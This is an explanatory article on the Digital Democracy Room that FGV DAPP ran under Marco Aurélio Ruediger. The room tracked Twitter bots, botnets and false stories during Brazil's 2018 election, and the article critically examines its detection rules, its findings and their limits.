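# Marco Aurélio Ruediger's monitoring of bots and disinformation in Brazil's 2018 elections

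## Ruediger, FGV DAPP and the Digital Democracy Room

In 2018 the sociologist Marco Aurélio Ruediger directed the Department of Public Policy Analysis (FGV DAPP, from its Portuguese initials) at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian higher-education and research foundation. The department, based in Rio de Janeiro, ran the Digital Democracy Room (Sala de Democracia Digital, or #observa2018) during that year's general election. Its analysts followed what Brazilians posted about the candidates on social media and looked for automated accounts and false stories.

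Ruediger's background is as much in public administration as in the study of the internet. He earned a doctorate in sociology at IUPERJ, a research institute in Rio, and a master's degree at the New School for Social Research in New York. He then served as undersecretary of public administration for the state of Rio de Janeiro and as director of information for the city government, according to *Marco Aurelio Ruediger*, a biographical note from ESMPU, the training school of Brazil's federal prosecutors. He later became dean of FGV's communication school, which grew out of DAPP. *Marco Ruediger*, his profile on the school's site, also lists him as a member of the internet and elections council of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), the federal court that organises Brazil's elections and rules on campaign disputes.

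FGV DAPP dates from 2012 and covered public policy in general, including elections. FGV Comunicação describes it as a centre for applied social research that combined linguistics, sociology, communication, statistics and information technology to study public debate, with Twitter and Facebook as its main sources. The department turned more directly to elections in August 2017 with a study of bots in Brazilian politics since 2014.

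### Why the department expected trouble

Brazilian politics had been bitter for four years. Dilma Rousseff of the centre-left Workers' Party (PT) narrowly won re-election as president in 2014, and the Senate removed her from office in 2016 for breaking budget laws. Critics called her impeachment a coup. Her vice president and successor, Michel Temer, became deeply unpopular. When the Room opened, Ruediger described the situation as "extremely polarized" and expected it to get worse.

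Much of this argument took place online. The Reuters Institute (2018) found in its annual survey of 37 countries that two thirds of Brazilians with internet access used social media for news. Facebook led with 52 percent, followed by WhatsApp with 48 and YouTube with 34. Only about 14 percent used Twitter, which matters for the Room because the data for its work on bots came from Twitter.

New rules also allowed candidates to pay to promote posts on social media, provided that the advertising ran through the candidate's or party's own profile (RioOnWatch, *Countdown to Brazil's 2018 Elections, Part 7*, 2018). FGV DAPP's March 2018 policy paper, *Robôs, redes sociais e política no Brasil*, warned that the new law might open the way for campaigns to run bots with public money, and that bots would spread false stories very fast.

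The same paper somewhat overstates how new the regulation was. It describes 2014 as having no rules on internet campaigning, but also reports that the TSE fined Rousseff's coalition and a marketing company R$30,000 that year for illegal campaigning on a website, so some rules were already in force. The main change in 2018 was that campaigns were allowed to pay for reach.

The researchers' own findings also gave them reason to worry. In FGV DAPP's earlier bot study, *Robôs, redes sociais e política no Brasil* (2017), they had reported automated accounts in the 2014 campaign and the 2017 general strike, and had urged Brazilians to map the problem before the election year began. By the end of 2017 they were also finding bots in the discussion of the likely presidential candidates.

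### The election

Brazilians voted for president, Congress and state governors on 7 October 2018, with runoffs for president and some governorships on 28 October. Former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the PT led the early polls from prison, but a corruption conviction barred him from running. The party replaced him with Fernando Haddad, a former mayor of São Paulo. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman and former army captain, ran for the small Social Liberal Party. On 6 September an attacker stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally in the state of Minas Gerais. Bolsonaro survived, took about 46 percent of the vote in the first round against Haddad's 29, and won the runoff with 55.1 percent to 44.9.

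### Bots, interactions and maps

An automated account, or bot (*robô* in Portuguese), is an account whose posts are produced wholly or partly by software. FGV DAPP acknowledged that some bots harmlessly publish news or answer customers, and said it was concerned with bots that pollute a discussion or promote something maliciously. A botnet is a group of bots that act together, for example by posting the same text at the same moment.

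An interaction is one user's engagement with another user's post, such as a retweet on Twitter. When the Room gave a percentage for bots, it usually meant their share of interactions, not their share of accounts. For example, if 10 of the 1,000 accounts in a discussion are bots, and they produce 200 of its 1,000 retweets, then bots make up 1 percent of the accounts but produce 20 percent of the interactions.

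An interaction map is a network diagram that groups accounts into clusters according to how often they interact. The analysts then describe each cluster, often by its political leaning, and a cluster with such a label is a camp. The map for the first televised presidential debate, on 9 August, shows how this worked in practice. The analysts collected 1.07 million tweets and 643,000 retweets containing the candidates' names, and six clusters stood out, as they reported in DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*, a series from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab:

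| Cluster, as the analysts described it | Share of profiles |
|---|---|
| Jokes and irony about the candidates' performance | 35.2% |
| Supporters of Bolsonaro | 19.2% |
| Left-leaning opponents of Bolsonaro with no preferred candidate | 17.0% |
| Right-leaning accounts: opponents of Bolsonaro, supporters of Geraldo Alckmin, people who wanted João Amoêdo in the debate | 13.1% |
| Left-leaning accounts and supporters of Lula | 8.8% |
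| Mainly supporters of Ciro Gomes, a candidate of the left | 3.6% |

The largest cluster was not a political camp. The right-leaning cluster mixed supporters of two candidates with people whom the analysts identified only by their dislike of a third. These labels are judgements about a group and may not fit every account in it. The percentages here are shares of profiles, while the bot percentage in the same analysis is a share of interactions, so they are not directly comparable.

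### How the Room worked

FGV DAPP launched the Digital Democracy Room on 25 July 2018 at a seminar on social media and elections. The ESMPU biography dates Ruediger's direction of it to 2019, which is wrong about the start but understandable, since the project continued after the election. When Ruediger testified to a congressional inquiry into fake news in November 2019, the Room had just published another report on bots, according to FGV's *Study on use of bots on social networks is presented*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Democracy Room* (2022) records that the Room later expanded to work with partners in Argentina, Colombia and Peru.

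In its launch announcement, *2018 elections* (2018), FGV promised free daily analyses of public policy debate, campaign themes, and attempts to manipulate the political process through bots and fake news. Amaro Grassi, the DAPP researcher who gave the opening lecture, said the idea was "to have a real impact on the Brazilian public agenda", so the team meant to take part in the public conversation it was measuring.

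FGV also promised a "technical, impartial and nonpartisan editorial line", but nobody outside the project was responsible for enforcing it. The department's March policy paper had linked bots to material from the rival 2014 campaigns of Rousseff, Aécio Neves of the centre-right PSDB, and the environmentalist Marina Silva, which is some evidence of impartiality. That is harder to show for the many small choices in the everyday work, such as which topics to follow and what to call a cluster.

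The analysts' work on the August debate was fairly typical. They first counted the Twitter posts that mentioned the candidates and found 1.59 million between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. They then built the interaction map and estimated how much of the activity came from bots. Finally, they ranked news articles about the debate by their engagement on Facebook and Twitter over 24 hours and checked the top articles for false stories.

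To identify false statements, the Room's analysts relied on Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency that had rated eight of the candidates' statements in the debate as false. The analysts then looked at whether Twitter users were repeating the errors or merely discussing the same subject. For example, when Marina Silva gave a wrong figure for households without adequate sanitation, more users complained about how she had handled the topic than cited the figure. In this analysis, Lupa judged the statements and the Room measured how far they spread, so RioOnWatch was a little imprecise in describing the Room as measuring which information in circulation was false.

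Facebook also served as a gauge of the candidates' own popularity online. According to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, a report covering 7 July to 6 August put Bolsonaro at an average of 111,590 interactions per post and Lula at 111,405, with Amoêdo, of the New Party, third at 43,453. Such numbers show how strongly a page's followers respond, but they are no substitute for a poll. Ciro Gomes, who ranked below Amoêdo on Facebook, came third in the election.

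None of these analyses drew on WhatsApp, although almost half of the Reuters Institute's respondents found news there. WhatsApp groups are private, so researchers could not collect their messages as they could public tweets. The Room's account therefore covers the more public part of the campaign. Other Brazilian projects tried different approaches, including Checazap, which had young people from the outskirts of Rio and São Paulo check content from WhatsApp groups.

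Beyond the daily analyses, the team published summaries and longer reports. About a month into the campaign, it counted more than 22 million Twitter posts about the five leading candidates. Drawing on the same work, Congresso em Foco reported that references to Bolsonaro had reached 1.4 million in four hours on the day of the stabbing. In September, FGV DAPP also published *The state of misinformation* (2018), on synchronised posting by botnets during six days in August. It published two more studies in January 2019, after Bolsonaro had taken office. *Disinformation in the 2018 elections*, coordinated by Ruediger and Grassi (2019), examined how rumours and false news spread. *Bots and Brazil's electoral legal system*, by Ruediger, Liguori Filho and colleagues (2019), addressed the legal issues.

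FGV named only Ruediger and Grassi when it announced the Room, but the department's bot studies give a better idea of who was behind the work. The 2017 study had eleven authors, including Ana Freitas, Andressa Contarato, Carolina Taboada and Thomas Traumann. The March 2018 paper, whose English version is *Bots, social networks and politics in Brazil*, had six: Ruediger, Grassi, Ana Lúcia Guedes, Josefina Borghi, Lucas Roberto da Silva and Danilo Carvalho. Silva and Carvalho had also worked on the first study with Ruediger and Grassi, so judging by the author lists, these four were the continuing core of the bot research.

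### Partners and money

The Room had a long list of partners at its launch:

| Role | Partners |
|---|---|
| International organisations | Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington; National Democratic Institute (NDI), which supports democratic institutions abroad; Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor |
| University research centres | Visualization and Data Analytics Research Center (VIDA) at New York University; Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute |
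| Other parts of FGV | The São Paulo law school (Direito SP); FGV Projetos |
| Other partners | Instituto de Tecnologia e Equidade (IT&E); Rustcon |
| Media partners | CBN, a radio network; the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*; the news site Nexo Jornal; the fact-checkers Lupa; Elo Company |
| Observer committee | An international group from universities, civil society and government |

It is much clearer who they were than what each contributed. Lupa supplied fact-checking verdicts. The Atlantic Council gave the Room readers abroad through #ElectionWatch Latin America, a joint project of two of its centres. On 17 August it published the analysis of the August debate in English under Ruediger's name (Ruediger, 2018, *#ElectionWatch*). FGV specified no task for VIDA or the Oxford laboratory in the announcement, and their inclusion is weak evidence that they endorsed the bot-detection method.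 The observer committee was to be in constant contact with the researchers and "share experiences". FGV listed no members and described no power to review findings before publication, so the committee looks more like a network of advisers than a form of oversight.

FGV did not say in the announcement who paid for the Room. Omidyar Network funds projects of this kind, but FGV listed it as a partner, not a funder. In a later project list, FGV Comunicação placed the Digital Democracy Room under the name of the National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-making foundation that the US Congress finances. The description there concerns elections across Latin America, which fits the project's second phase better than its first. The list is therefore good evidence that American money supported the Room at some point, but weak evidence that it did so in 2018.

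The same list includes a grant to the department for a study of hate speech in Brazil's 2020 elections. The money came from Facebook, one of the two companies whose platforms the department had monitored in 2018.

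## How the team identified automated accounts

FGV DAPP calculated its bot percentages in four steps. Its analysts collected tweets by keyword, flagged accounts whose posting looked automated, mapped the interactions, and calculated the share that involved flagged accounts. According to FGV, the department refined the method in its August 2017 study. In 2018, it reported using a single method for both its July and August analyses.

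### From keywords to camps

The choice of keywords matters because a tweet that contains none of them never enters the data. According to *Nem tão #simples assim* (2017), FGV DAPP's handbook on its social media methods, researchers list the words people might use for a subject, including slang and misspellings, combine them with logical operators, and run trial searches to weed out irrelevant results. For the lower house's vote on Rousseff's impeachment in April 2016, they used hundreds of terms. Some terms work only briefly. In March 2015 the prosecutor general released a list of politicians associated with the Lava Jato corruption investigation, and for 48 hours the word "list" on Brazilian Twitter referred only to that subject.

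A search for the candidates' names, like the one used for the August 2018 debate, is simple and fairly precise, but it misses posts that don't name a candidate, such as "what a terrible answer".

On the map, each account is a point. A line joins two accounts when one retweets the other, and each further retweet adds weight to the line. The analysts load the network into the free program Gephi and divide it with the Louvain method, which searches for the grouping with the highest modularity. This score rises when accounts have more links inside their own cluster than chance would produce. The method moves single accounts between clusters as long as the score improves, then treats each cluster as one large account and repeats the process. Every account ends up in one cluster. The analysts then read the most popular tweets in each cluster to work out what its members have in common.

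This method works best when the politics are simple. On the eve of the 2014 runoff, the map showed Neves's supporters on one side and Rousseff's on the other, with the press in between. The map of the June 2013 street protests was much harder to label. Its largest cluster, with almost 29 percent of mentions, formed around online celebrities, including an openly left-wing YouTuber and another hostile to the PT. FGV DAPP also treats a retweet as a sign of agreement, although people sometimes retweet a post to mock it. The bot percentage for any camp therefore depends partly on which accounts the software assigned to it.

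### Two rules for flagging accounts

In its March 2018 paper on the 2014 campaign, FGV DAPP documented two rules:

- **Speed.** Flag an account that published more than one message in under a second, and did so more than once.
- **Identical posts.** Flag accounts that published exactly the same text at the same date and time.

The speed rule applies to each account separately. Very few people can post twice within a second by hand, and requiring this to happen more than once keeps a single glitch from flagging an account. The identical-posts rule compares accounts with each other, so it is better for finding botnets.

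Retweets complicate the identical-posts rule because everyone who retweets a message publishes the same text. FGV DAPP does not specify whether "the same time" means the same minute or the same second. Even within the same second, two strangers could easily retweet the same joke during a busy discussion such as the August 2018 debate, when Twitter users mentioned the candidates about 147 times per second on average. A single match is therefore weak evidence, but dozens of matches between the same accounts would be very strong.

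In 2017 the team probably also used the label on each tweet that named the software that sent it, such as "Twitter for iPhone". *Das milícias digitais ao comportamento coordenado*, a study by Santos, Ituassu and colleagues of bots in the 2020 mayoral elections, says the 2017 method considered both the interval between tweets and the use of automation platforms. It does not say whether an account had to meet both criteria or just one. When FGV DAPP returned to the 2017 datasets in March 2018, it mentioned only the speed rule.

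### The 2017 study and the choice of denominator

The August 2017 study gave these shares of Twitter interactions for bots:

| Discussion | Interactions counted | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 presidential election | The whole discussion | Over 10% |
| 2014 second round | Among supporters of Neves | Almost 20% |
| Impeachment protests | Among supporters of Rousseff | Over 20% |
| 2017 general strike | Among supporters of the strike | Over 20% |

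Ruediger and colleagues reported the first three figures, and FGV DAPP reported the one for the strike. The 2014 election figure covers a whole discussion, but each of the others covers only a single camp, so bots did not necessarily produce a fifth of everything Brazilians tweeted about the strike or the impeachment.

Bots' share of interactions can be much higher in one camp than in the debate as a whole. Suppose a hypothetical debate has 10,000 interactions, 2,000 of them from one camp. If bots produce 18 percent of that camp's interactions and 3 percent of the rest, they produce 360 plus 240, or 600, which is 6 percent of the debate. Either 18 percent or 6 percent would be accurate in a headline that named the group measured.

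FGV DAPP did not always specify which group a percentage covered. In March 2018 it said that bot interactions had reached as much as 20 percent at key moments such as TV Globo's second-round debate in 2014, without mentioning that the figure, almost 20 percent, was for Neves's supporters. The Wilson Center's *Bots in Brazil*, an English-language summary of the research, gives over 10 percent for the same debate. It also reports that bots were concentrated at the political extremes. If so, percentages for the most partisan camps will usually be well above the percentage for the whole discussion.

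The numerator is also somewhat ambiguous. At various times the department wrote of interactions that bots "provoked", "motivated" or "influenced". A bot's retweet of a person clearly belongs in the count, but it is less clear whether retweets of a bot by 500 people do. Counting them would measure the bot's reach as well as its own activity.

### Tracing the 2014 botnets

The March 2018 paper contains the most detailed demonstration of the method. FGV DAPP used the identical-posts rule to identify 699 linked accounts that leaned towards Neves. Of these, 508 were created on 2 and 3 August 2013 and last posted between 5 October 2014, the day of the first round, and 2 November, a week after the runoff. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for so many accounts sharing this pattern.

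The paper's arithmetic is less reliable. It gives a total of 773,703 posts and an average of 419 per account, but dividing that total by the 699 accounts gives about 1,107. One footnote links to an article of 6 November 2014 on the Brazilian political site Conversa Afiada, and the article's address already contains the phrase "699 perfis falsos" (699 fake profiles). FGV DAPP cites it to show that others had noticed the bots at the time. But two separate searches would be unlikely to find exactly the same number of accounts, so the team may have worked from a list that was already in circulation. If so, the accounts would be just as suspicious, but they would be weaker evidence that the rule can find a botnet on its own.

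To see what the accounts had promoted, the team then downloaded the last 200 tweets of each account and examined about 30,000 links. The paper lists 383 shares of links to sites of Neves or the PSDB, including an invitation to make a campaign avatar and a notice that a debate would be available in sign language. It also lists 401 shares of Marina Silva's site, some from the last days before the first round, when Silva was still running against Neves. Promoting both candidates fits a network for hire at least as well as one that belonged to the Neves campaign.

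The team then used public records to find out who was behind the websites. Brazil's domain registry showed that the PSDB's branch in Minas Gerais owned Neves's web address. Other links led to Storm Security, a technology contractor. The TSE's campaign accounts recorded three payments of R$56,000 each to the company, totaling R$168,000.

For Rousseff's campaign, the analysts applied the speed rule to four datasets from the 2017 study, covering two Globo debates in 2014, the pro-impeachment protests and the general strike. They flagged 16,877 accounts. Of these, 430 had shared links to Muda Mais, a pro-Rousseff site, and 79 had shared links to her official site. The paper connects Muda Mais to Polis Propaganda, a marketing firm that had invoiced the PT for a total of R$3.1 million. Its evidence is a TSE injunction, but the passage it quotes was the argument of Silva's coalition, which had requested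 the injunction.

The team found the 699 accounts and the 430 in different ways, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that Neves had more bots. The paper calls both groups botnets, but the evidence of coordination is much weaker for the 430. Those accounts posted very fast and shared links to the same popular site, but enthusiastic supporters using posting software could have done the same.

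FGV DAPP found that bots shared links to certain sites and that the campaigns had paid companies connected with those sites. It acknowledged the main limit of this analysis, which is that it does not show that either campaign bought bots. Anyone can share a public link, including a volunteer or someone who sells fake accounts, and most campaigns pay a contractor for their website. Other evidence makes it more plausible that the campaigns were involved. A Wilson Center summary mentions a leaked government memorandum from early 2015 that described both campaigns as using bots. It also cites researchers at the Federal University of Espírito Santo, who saw mentions of Neves triple in the first 15 minutes of a 2014 debate. The memorandum is the better evidence, since mentions of a candidate naturally rise when a televised debate begins.

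The paper's evidence for a Russian link is weaker. The team looked at 404 profile pictures from the 699 accounts and found many with Russian connections. The paper names 17 accounts as examples. One picture showed Red Square, another showed a car with a Russian number plate, and two had the same Borat meme with a Russian caption. FGV DAPP inferred that the campaign's bots may have come from abroad, "above all" from Russia. The pictures suggest that whoever made the accounts took images from Russian websites, but they do not show who ran the accounts in 2014. Anyone can copy a picture, and a Brazilian customer could buy ready-made accounts from a Russian seller without any involvement by the Russian state.

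### False positives and misses

A case from 2019 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a single account is automated. After the magazine *Veja* called a pro-Bolsonaro account a bot, the account replied with a photograph of a woman in her sixties holding up a calendar with the day's date. DFRLab's *Is this granny a bot?* found that the account had once posted 11 times in one second. Its first such burst came three days before the 2018 runoff. It had averaged 106 tweets a day, and 76 percent of its posts were retweets.

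But the account also posted less at night, and its operator answered the researchers' questions in original messages. The operator blamed faulty timestamps. DFRLab checked the times in two sources and found no such pattern in its own researchers' accounts. It concluded that the account was probably a "cyborg", run by a person with some help from software.

FGV DAPP's speed rule would have flagged this account, correctly if the definition of a bot includes partly automated accounts. The percentage of interactions attributed to bots would still be somewhat misleading, because it would include those the operator posted by hand. The software label would not have helped, because Twitter listed the tweets as coming from an iPhone.

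Other accounts could trip the rules for more ordinary reasons. News organisations schedule posts for peak hours, and their tools may publish several articles within the same second. Two local branches of a party might schedule the same announcement for noon. Both examples involve automation without deception, but the rules cannot distinguish them from a malicious botnet. The speed rule also puts no limit on the observation period, so very active users have more chances to be flagged than occasional ones. Because very active users also produce more interactions, wrongly flagging one of them raises the bot percentage more than wrongly flagging an average account.

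Even a low error rate can matter when bots are rare. If a discussion has 100,000 accounts and 1,000 are bots, a rule that catches 800 of the bots and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people would flag 990 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human. FGV DAPP gives no error rate for either rule, so we can't tell how close its results come to this example.

A bot that posts once every two minutes never breaks the speed rule, yet it produces 720 posts a day, ten times the average that DFRLab regards as suspicious. If its owner also varies the wording, the identical-posts rule will not find it either. Neither rule is likely to catch people paid to post at a normal human pace. These misses lower the percentages, and there is no reason to expect the false positives, which raise them, to cancel this out.

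### What counts as a bot

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of a bot, and whether a paid poster should count as a miss depends on the definition used. Lourenço (2024), in *Social Robots*, proposes "social bot" as an umbrella term for any profile with some degree of automation. The term covers fully automated bots and cyborgs. Lourenço also includes sockpuppets, which are several accounts controlled by one person, and meatpuppets, which a group of people runs, usually for the same organisation. Including them stretches the term, since people can run both kinds without automation.

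Others define these accounts by their purpose. *A militância forjada dos bots* treats political bots as social bots programmed to influence political discussion, for instance by endorsing or smearing a candidate. Gravato and Denicoli, in *O uso de perfis de Interferência para manipulação da opinião pública*, do not require automation and group bots with fake profiles and human supporters as "interference profiles". By contrast, da Costa's *Civic Bots* (2026) studies automation as a tool of activism. FGV DAPP said it was concerned with malicious bots, which is a definition by purpose, but its rules use only timing and text.

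The choice of criterion can also change the size of the gap between political camps. Santos and colleagues ran several tests on accounts that had commented on candidates' tweets in 2020, comparing a large cluster that attacked Bolsonaro's opponents with another that supported left-wing candidates. The left-wing cluster had less than half as many bots as the other when judged by the timing and volume of posts, 72 percent as many when judged by hashtags and mentions, and 66 percent as many when judged by the emotional tone of the posts. FGV DAPP's speed rule is closest to the timing test, so its comparisons between camps may also depend on the choice of criterion.

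These tests came from PegaBot, a tool that one of the Room's partners, IT&E, had helped to develop. Its scores combine many signals, which makes them harder to follow than FGV DAPP's rules, such as the speed rule. For example, Santos and colleagues say that neutral language makes PegaBot less likely to classify an account as a bot, while Lourenço says it makes PegaBot more likely to do so.

### Twitter's objection

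In 2018 Twitter argued that outside researchers could not identify automated accounts properly. It was responding to Trending Botics, a bot monitor built by Congresso em Foco and the advertising agency FCB Brasil, not to FGV DAPP. Trending Botics used Botometer, an American program that scores accounts on many features. Twitter called such studies "methodologically flawed" because they used only external signals, which were very limited compared with the company's own information. It added that the public data did not reflect, in real time, its measures to stop automated content from influencing discussions.

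Both points also apply to FGV DAPP. Twitter could see private information, such as how people logged in, that would help distinguish a person who posts quickly from a program. And if Twitter had already hidden a bot's posts from most users, a researcher could still count them and overestimate the bot's influence. But Twitter was defending its own product, and its statement included no figures that could be compared with the outside estimates.

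FGV DAPP argued that others could replicate its 2014 study and verify the method because all the data came from open sources. This is largely true of the financial records, since the paper reproduces registry entries and invoices that anyone can look up. The tweets are harder to check. Some accounts disappear, and those that stay active eventually no longer have their 2014 posts among their last 200. Three of the Neves links were already dead when the paper came out. A full list of the 699 accounts would have helped more than additional invoices.

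Replication would answer only part of Twitter's objection. A second team that applied the speed rule to the same tweets should flag the same 16,877 accounts, including any flagged by mistake. To find out how many were automated, someone would have to check a sample by hand, much as DFRLab did with one account, and some cases would still be uncertain.

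## What the monitoring found in 2018

FGV DAPP's estimates of bot activity in 2018 ranged from about 3 percent to more than 20 percent of interactions. The analysts were measuring different discussions, so the variation doesn't necessarily mean that bots became less active during the campaign.

| Period | What the analysts examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 June | Retweets about Lula or Bolsonaro | Bots made over 20% |
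| July | Interactions in the online political debate | Bots motivated up to 22% |
| 9 August | Interactions about the first televised debate | Bots influenced about 3% |
| 8–13 August | Posts by bots about the election and the candidates | Botnets often posted in sync |

The June and July figures may come from the same study. The Wilson Center gives the June dates and counts retweets, while the analysis that DFRLab published refers to "the July 2018 debate" and counts interactions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the team collected tweets in June and published the results in July, or if collection ran from June into July. It is safer to treat the figures as one finding than as two that confirm each other.

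FGV DAPP called the bots' 3 percent share of the discussion about the August debate low compared with the earlier 22 percent. But "up to 22 percent" sounds like the highest value among several groups or moments, while the 3 percent covers a whole discussion. A televised debate also attracts many people who rarely tweet about politics. Their jokes and complaints reduce the bots' share of the total, even if the bots are as active as before.

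The finding about botnets comes from FGV DAPP's September report, which covers six days, including the day of the debate. The two results are compatible, since a small number of bots can still be well organised. The synchronisation is weaker evidence of organisation if the team chose the accounts using the identical-posts rule, because that rule selects accounts that post together and makes some synchronisation inevitable.

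Ruediger's slides *Desinformação & Democracia*, later shown in the Senate, give separate bot figures for four camps in the 2018 elections: 17.8 percent for blue, 13.2 percent for red, 4.6 percent for orange (centre-right) and 2.7 percent for pink (centre-left). The slides do not name the blue and red camps, but on the August debate map blue was Bolsonaro's supporters and red was the left and Lula's supporters. If the colours mean the same here, the figures fit the department's earlier finding that bots were concentrated at the political extremes.

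The slides give no dates or dataset for these figures. The figures don't come from the August debate map, where orange was the cluster around Ciro Gomes, a candidate of the left. It is also unclear what they are percentages of. Another slide reports 250 bots among 1,521 users, so the camp figures could also be shares of accounts. The large gap between the two outer camps and the two central ones is probably meaningful. The gap between blue and red is under five points, and without an error rate for the method it is weak evidence that one side used more bots.

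### The debate of 9 August

If the 3 percent refers to the 643,000 retweets in the debate sample, bots were involved in roughly 19,000 of them. The most popular hashtag was the neutral #debateband, with 572,000 mentions, while #estoucombolsonaro ("I'm with Bolsonaro") had 177,000.

According to DFRLab, of the eight statements Lupa had rated false, only those on gun control and printed votes concerned topics that mobilised many Twitter users. Most users discussed the topics without repeating the false information. One exception was Gomes's claim that the wife of Sergio Moro, the best-known judge in the Lava Jato cases, received a housing allowance. Gomes corrected it during the debate, and the tweet apologising for it was among those with the most engagement.

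Counting mentions can also make a false story look more successful than it was. Another candidate, Cabo Daciolo, linked Gomes to the Foro de São Paulo, a real forum of left-wing parties, and to "Ursal", a fictitious union of socialist republics in Latin America. The two names drew 80,400 mentions, but many were jokes, and only a few people took Daciolo seriously.

More troublingly, the analysts found that an article Lupa had labelled false was among the ten most popular news stories, for the first time since the pre-campaign period began. The article came from a website called República de Curitiba and claimed that Twitter had removed mentions of Bolsonaro during the debate.

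Twitter users referred to the supposed removal more than 32,000 times, mostly without linking to the article. The most popular post, with over 7,700 retweets, came from Bolsonaro's account, so the claim owed much of its reach to a candidate with a large following. The percentage of bots does not measure that influence, and a ranking of links measures only part of it.

News events also explain several of the peaks in the Room's summary of the first month of the campaign. Congresso em Foco reported that mentions of Marina Silva peaked on 17 August, after a confrontation with Bolsonaro in another debate. Mentions of Gomes peaked on 11 September, when BuzzFeed published a video in which he joked about having said "Beyoncé" instead of "A, B or C" in an old interview.

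### Accounts from abroad

FGV DAPP's boldest claim during the campaign was that people in other countries were trying to influence the election on Twitter. It described two networks, one with links to Russian media and the American alt-right, and another of Latin American bots that supported the PT.

The first network had 232 accounts, which the analysts had picked out because they spread false stories about paedophilia. Between 1 August and 26 September, these accounts posted 8,185 tweets in Portuguese about Brazilian politics. Of the 232, 98 had also joined debates about Germany's election, 87 about the American election, 66 about Brexit and 55 about France's election. Their recent posts were in more than 40 languages, of which Portuguese was the sixth most common. The source with the most interactions was RT, a Russian state television channel.

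The second network was much smaller:

| Country | Bots | Posts, 14–24 August |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 117 | 332 |
| Argentina | 11 | 18 |
| Cuba | 6 | 39 |
| Ecuador | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 138 | 400 |

In the article on DFRLab's site, FGV DAPP concluded that the networks "indicate external attempts to influence the electoral debate in Brazil". Any such attempt probably had little effect, because the accounts posted so little. The 232 accounts together averaged about 144 tweets a day. Their eight-week total was less than 0.04 percent of the 22 million posts about the five leading candidates that the Room counted in a single month. The 138 bots averaged about three posts each. A few posts can still reach a large audience if popular accounts share them, but FGV DAPP did not report how often Brazilians shared these.

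The evidence about who ran the accounts is also weak. The best evidence that the first network was foreign is that it posted about elections in several countries, which is unusual for an ordinary Brazilian voter. But this also fits people who follow far-right politics internationally, including Brazilians living abroad. Only 99 of the 232 accounts shared their location. Someone can read and retweet RT without working for the Russian government.

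It is unclear why the team classified the accounts in the second network as bots. The speed rule cannot flag an account with fewer than three posts, and the Argentine accounts averaged fewer than two. The team must have flagged many of them based on their other tweets or by a different rule.

Another study suggests that Russian media had little direct presence in the campaign on Twitter. *News and Political Information Consumption in Brazil* (Machado, Kira et al., 2018), an Oxford memo, classified 68,409 links shared in late August and found that only 25 led to known Russian sources. This makes a large effort to promote Russian outlets unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Russian involvement by other means.

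FGV DAPP reported a coordinated campaign across Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp, but it presented data only from Twitter. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some accounts with an international history, and a few that appeared to come from neighbouring countries, posted about the Brazilian election.

### Distrust of the voting machines

Brazil has used electronic voting nationally since 1996, and no evidence of fraud has emerged. Bolsonaro had long wanted the machines to print each vote, and Congress approved this in 2015. In March 2018 the TSE decided to introduce printing in only 5 percent of machines, and on 6 June the Supreme Court suspended printing altogether because it could endanger the secrecy of the vote.

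FGV DAPP followed the reaction well before the Room opened. In *Voto impresso mobiliza mais de 230 mil menções em 4 meses* (2018), an analysis hosted by the legal news site JOTA, it counted more than 230,000 tweets about printed votes between 22 February and 15 June. That was almost twice as many as for Bolsa Família, the country's main cash-transfer programme for poor families. About 57,000 of the tweets came on 6 and 7 June. Users warned that the result might be manipulated, and some said the courts were trying to stop Bolsonaro from winning.

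The analysts found no significant use of bots in this discussion. Only about 30,000 users took part, and they averaged nearly eight tweets each. Posts by Bolsonaro and three of his sons received 10,454 retweets, or 7 percent of the total. The analysts' rules could have missed slower bots, but a committed group of real supporters seems the simplest explanation. FGV DAPP described the subject as confined to a niche of Twitter users.

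On 16 September Bolsonaro, still in hospital after being stabbed, said in a Facebook video that fraud was a real possibility in the second round and perhaps the first. The video had almost eight million views, according to DFRLab, which also counted 204,000 uses of the word "fraude" on Twitter that month.

A right-wing website published a related hoax, claiming that the electoral court had given the voting machines' security codes to Venezuela. DFRLab traced the claim to a tender for printing votes, which a British company with two Venezuelan owners had won. The company failed the court's test, and the tender was later cancelled. Carlos Bolsonaro, another of the candidate's sons, shared the website's article. The people spreading this claim were also easy to identify, so better bot detection would have made little difference.

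FGV DAPP followed up in 2020 by studying links on Facebook and YouTube that questioned Brazil's elections. In a column for Congresso em Foco, the department's researchers reported that 2018 had a large share of these posts. But on YouTube, September 2020 almost matched October 2018, even though the 2020 elections were only municipal. The most widely shared link on Facebook had circulated every year from 2016 to 2019. People kept reusing old accusations, which researchers could easily miss if they studied only one campaign.

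The January 2019 report on the fake news debate was more theoretical. Ruediger and Grassi drew on the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea of the network society and the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's work on the networked public sphere. They argued that fast digital communication had given political rumours an unprecedented reach. Their argument helps explain how a story could pass from a small website to a candidate's family and then to millions of people, but it does not measure how much of what Brazilians read in 2018 was false.

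### The gap on WhatsApp

Some of the most popular false stories about voting circulated on WhatsApp, where the Room could not monitor them. One used fake magazine covers that showed Gerardo de Icaza, an official of the Organization of American States, denouncing fraud in past elections. Icaza told Brazilian newspapers there was no reason to suspect the voting machines. Because WhatsApp encrypts its messages, DFRLab could not find out where the hoax began or how many people saw it.

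Researchers could still study groups with public invitation links. For *Poder Computacional*, a study by the technology and society institute ITS Rio, Caio Machado and Marco Konopacki monitored 110 open political groups from 17 to 23 October, between the two rounds. They collected 26,487 messages. The ten most active users sent 2,292 of these, an average of 229 each, compared with about 10 for users in general. One sent nine messages in ten seconds. Eight of the ten had no real name on their profile and used an impersonal picture, and they mostly sent photos, videos and other media.

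The study concluded that these ten users were very probably bots or cyborgs, but that may be too confident. An average of 229 messages a week is about 33 a day, which an enthusiastic person can easily send, and someone who forwards several pictures at once can send many messages within seconds.

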